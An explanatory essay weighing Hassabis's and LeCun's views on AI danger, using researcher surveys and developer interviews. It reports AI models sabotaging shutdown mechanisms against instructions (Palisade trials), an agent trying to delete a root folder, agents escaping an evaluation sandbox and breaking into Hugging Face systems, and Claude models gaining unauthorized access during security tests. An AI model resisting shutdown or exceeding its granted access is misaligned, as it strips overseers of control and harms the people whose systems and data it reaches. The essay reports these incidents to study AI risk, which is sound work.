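Yann LeCun objects to the other half of the remark. He doesn't think there is much danger to realize.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because it helped their ancestors survive and compete, they wrote. AI did not evolve this way, so it would want power only if somebody built in that desire. In June 2023 LeCun told reporters in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. He said engineers would make the technology safe as they developed it, and wouldn't build a design that turned out to be unsafe.

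Hassabis's question about what would stop everyone else from building an unsafe AI system remains, and the turbojet comparison supports his position more than LeCun's. Passengers can trust jet engines partly because regulators ground the ones that fail their tests, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an AI agency similar to the American aviation regulator.

The argument from evolution is stronger. Mallaby told Mounk that he had believed it until he spent two hours in Geoffrey Hinton's kitchen. Hinton asked him to imagine a country that fears a cyberattack on its most powerful AI. Humans would react too slowly, so the country lets the AI defend itself. For sensible reasons, it has given the AI something like an instinct for self-preservation without any evolution.

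Some experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models and found that several sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In some conditions a model did so up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. LeCun could fairly answer that these are language models, which he has long considered the wrong route to human-level AI, and that he would build something else. But the leading laboratories are building language models, so his answer doesn't resolve Hassabis's question about everyone else.

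The argument about domination also doesn't address misuse. A person can use a drug-design system to make poisons even if the system has no malice of its own. LeCun has long advocated open models, and Hassabis told Mallaby that nobody can say what would stop bad actors from repurposing one.

### Who gains from a warning

In October 2023, LeCun also accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei on X of lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield established companies from competition. He argued that if governments come to believe AI might destroy humanity, they will restrict open research and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies. Other critics say talk of doom is advertising, because it makes the companies' products sound very powerful.

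If alarm were good for business, though, the biggest technology companies should be spreading it, but most of their leaders play down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology.

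This is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but LeCun's accusation was narrower. Huang sells chips to everyone and Zuckerberg was giving models away, so both stood to lose from strict rules, as did LeCun while he worked for Meta. A frontier laboratory might benefit from the same rules, though.

Altman's record is more useful, because he runs such a laboratory. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By September 2024, when OpenAI was much closer to making money, the only specific drawback he mentioned in an essay on the future of AI was disruption to jobs. If fear helped sell AI, he would more likely have kept up the warnings. Google and OpenAI also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models, although companies seeking regulatory capture might simply have wanted a different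 bill.

Hassabis's worry is almost certainly sincere. He met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety before DeepMind existed, when he had no market to protect or product to advertise. The rules he now wants could still suit Google. He told Axios that being tested as a frontier laboratory would be a "prestige kind of asset", which is close to what LeCun suspected. His proposal does exempt small rivals from the tests, which a company trying to crush them would be unlikely to do. But he also wants the industry to have seats on the board, which would give the large laboratories some say in how long that exemption lasts.

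## The evidence: did AI builders know, and did knowing restrain them?

Hassabis assumed that many builders hadn't noticed the danger and that those who did notice it would take more care. Researchers have gathered evidence on both assumptions, some of which was already public when he spoke to Perrigo.

### What published researchers thought in 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's major conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

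*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported survey results on 4 August, about three months before the TIME interview. For the main question about danger, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero. The share who wanted society to make safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69%.

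These figures do little to undermine the remark, because Hassabis said only that "many" builders are unaware. If the answers were typical, the quarter who put the chance at zero would represent more than 1,000 of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. Some of them had presumably considered the argument and rejected it, as LeCun had, but the published answers don't distinguish them from people who had never thought about it.

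A bigger problem with using the survey against Hassabis is that respondents saw the words "human extinction" on the form, so someone who had never thought about the subject could still answer 10%. The AI Impacts survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers think of the danger unprompted, which is what Hassabis was talking about.

The question also concerned future machines, whereas Hassabis's experimentalists are already holding the material. Another part of the survey suggests this difference mattered. AI Impacts summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may do exactly what people ask but wreck something they forgot to mention. Of those who answered, 82% called this problem at least moderately important. But 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable.

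The low response rate could have biased the results, since people who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it. Katja Grace, who ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun, noted in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the invitation used broad terms and didn't mention AI risk. That makes such bias less likely, but we still don't know what the other 83% thought. Only 559 people answered the outcome question, fewer than the headline number of respondents.

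Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell to 38%, while 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Despite the fall, researchers were probably no less worried than before, because the average answers to two more direct questions about extinction barely changed.

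The repeat survey also covered misuse, which is closer to the examples in the TIME profile. In it, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 86% thought the same of false information, including deepfakes. But by then ChatGPT was famous and the Statement on AI Risk had been in the news, so these answers can't show what the same people had noticed a year earlier.

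Researchers were also changing their minds about how soon any of this would matter. In 2022, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up 13 years, to 2047. Researchers whose forecast shifts that much in a year may well know that a danger exists but be badly wrong about how close it is.

### What experts had heard of

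In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to measuring ignorance by asking AI experts how well they knew the basic ideas of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. This problem, how to get AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, is among the most basic in the subject. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that intelligent systems will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because those things help with almost any final goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental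 convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

This partly supports Hassabis, but people can understand a danger without knowing its technical name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. That is most of what instrumental convergence means, so a fair number must have accepted the idea without recognizing the term. Some 43% of the experts also had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning, but that doesn't mean they didn't know how to train a model.

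The link between knowledge and opinion is better evidence. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Hassabis would explain this by saying that people worry less because they haven't heard the arguments. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field's sample was small and included safety researchers, who are both well read and worried, so they could account for a good part of the difference.

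Field also tested whether a short warning would make people more concerned. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people completed this part of the study. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether information can change someone's mind, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a quick warning would be enough.

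About 77% of these experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so some must have agreed with both statements.

### Developers who build products with AI

Academics who publish at conferences are only a small part of the people Hassabis might have meant. Many more people now build AI products by connecting someone else's language model to a company's data and tools. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 such developers at IBM, each from a different product team, for about an hour. All were building agents for users, in areas such as customer support and information technology. The developers ranked risks to their product, then took one they had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the precautions against it.

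These developers were aware of risks in their agents. Nineteen of the 35 raised inaccuracy, which gets worse over many steps as each mistake feeds the next. Fourteen worried about leaks of confidential or personal information, and eight about agents breaking the rules developers had written for them. One developer's agent had alarmed the company's security team by trying to find and delete a root folder, which holds all the other files on a system.

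The developers were less aware of harms further removed from the product. They thought hard about whether an agent would fail, annoy customers or break the law, but much less about job losses or users' privacy. Nine said they had little guidance and had to work out the risks for themselves. Ignorance of these wider harms is more believable than never having heard that AI could be dangerous. A developer can know a great deal about how an agent might ruin a database and have no particular reason, in everyday work, to think about what thousands of such agents might do to everyone else.

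The study probably overstates how much developers know. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of their agents, and IBM had an AI ethics board and software for overseeing its AI. A hobbyist who downloads an open model has neither. The AI Impacts surveys would have missed that hobbyist too, because they went to published researchers, and fewer than 20 of Field's respondents worked in industry. There is therefore least evidence about the builders who are probably least aware of the danger. Hassabis's claim that many don't realize what they're holding is plausible for this group, but these studies can't confirm it.

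The IBM interviews also give some first evidence on whether awareness leads to restraint. Twenty-two developers said that precautions added engineering costs, and twelve said they made the agent perform worse. The loss of performance is hard to avoid, because the surest way to make an agent safer is to restrict what it can do, and customers want it to do more. Ten described safety work competing with business priorities, and nine put it off for lack of time. Fifteen thought somebody else was responsible for at least some of the risk. One, who called himself "the tech guy", said that if he couldn't make the agent's behavior reproducible, that was basically the organization's responsibility. The developers did add safeguards, often several at once, but they usually gave little attention to a known risk until it threatened the product.

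### Researchers who saw the risk and kept building

The stakes are much higher in the leading laboratories, where developers are trying to automate AI research. An AI system that could do this work would help build a better one, which might build a better one still, possibly faster than people could follow. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this prospect in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and most of the others were academics.

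Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their usual reason was that it would speed up every other danger. Many also feared that regulators and human understanding would fall behind.

All the researchers at frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of the risks, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves. But the companies were pursuing the technology anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made automated scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities, with a plan for automated researchers that would improve AI further.

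The academics were more skeptical, and several had hardly considered the possibility. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it. Another said that a person who raised such ideas at a university risked looking like a crackpot. If these interviews are typical, many AI researchers don't see the danger, but most of them aren't building the most dangerous systems, and the people who are building those systems discuss the danger at work.

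The divide has other possible explanations. Companies attract people who already believe AI will soon be extremely powerful, and their investors reward them for saying so. The academics may also be right that progress will run into obstacles. The study can't settle this. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through recommendations or personal contacts, and the interviewers sought out people with something to say on the subject. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of opinion in the field.

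The sample also can't show how often knowing the danger makes people stop, because it was unlikely to include researchers who had left AI for that reason. Some people do leave. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

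Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, so his staying is different from training a more powerful model despite the risk. He could reasonably think things would be worse without him. Anthropic is harder to excuse in this way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the company went on building frontier models.

### OpenAI's escaped agents and its pause

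OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a more direct test, because the company had seen its own systems do damage. In July it disclosed that AI agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation, according to Liu (2026) in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data.

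OpenAI was testing these agents because it thought they might be good at hacking. It knew they were dangerous but misjudged how well they were contained. Anthropic made a similar mistake. That same month, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests.

By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI eventually paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed frontier training without live internet access.

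OpenAI's pause is evidence that awareness can restrain a company. It stopped its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is more than the usual argument about competition would predict. Still, the pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Its chief executive had signed the Statement on AI Risk more than three years earlier, but a particular model getting onto the internet led to this pause, not a general belief that AI might be catastrophic. This is only one case, but it suggests that builders respond more readily to an incident they have seen than to a danger they acknowledge in general.

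Hassabis called the year's incidents "early warning shots" at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said they had not been very serious because today's systems "aren't that powerful yet", but that incidents could become serious in the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. This fits the caution he urged in 2022.

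Hassabis's "don't realize" is too generous to the companies behind these incidents, because they knew about the danger. They put their agents through security tests because they suspected what the agents could do, and afterwards they published what had gone wrong and kept building. Google DeepMind belongs in the same group, since it has its own record of racing.

Hassabis's proposals in Dublin were better suited to builders who already know they are holding dangerous material. He wanted a certification process that would be proportionate to the risks and could change quickly with the technology, and eventually an international framework. He also said AI companies could learn from biology and the nuclear sector about securing their systems. Governments inspect nuclear plants even though the staff know the material is dangerous.
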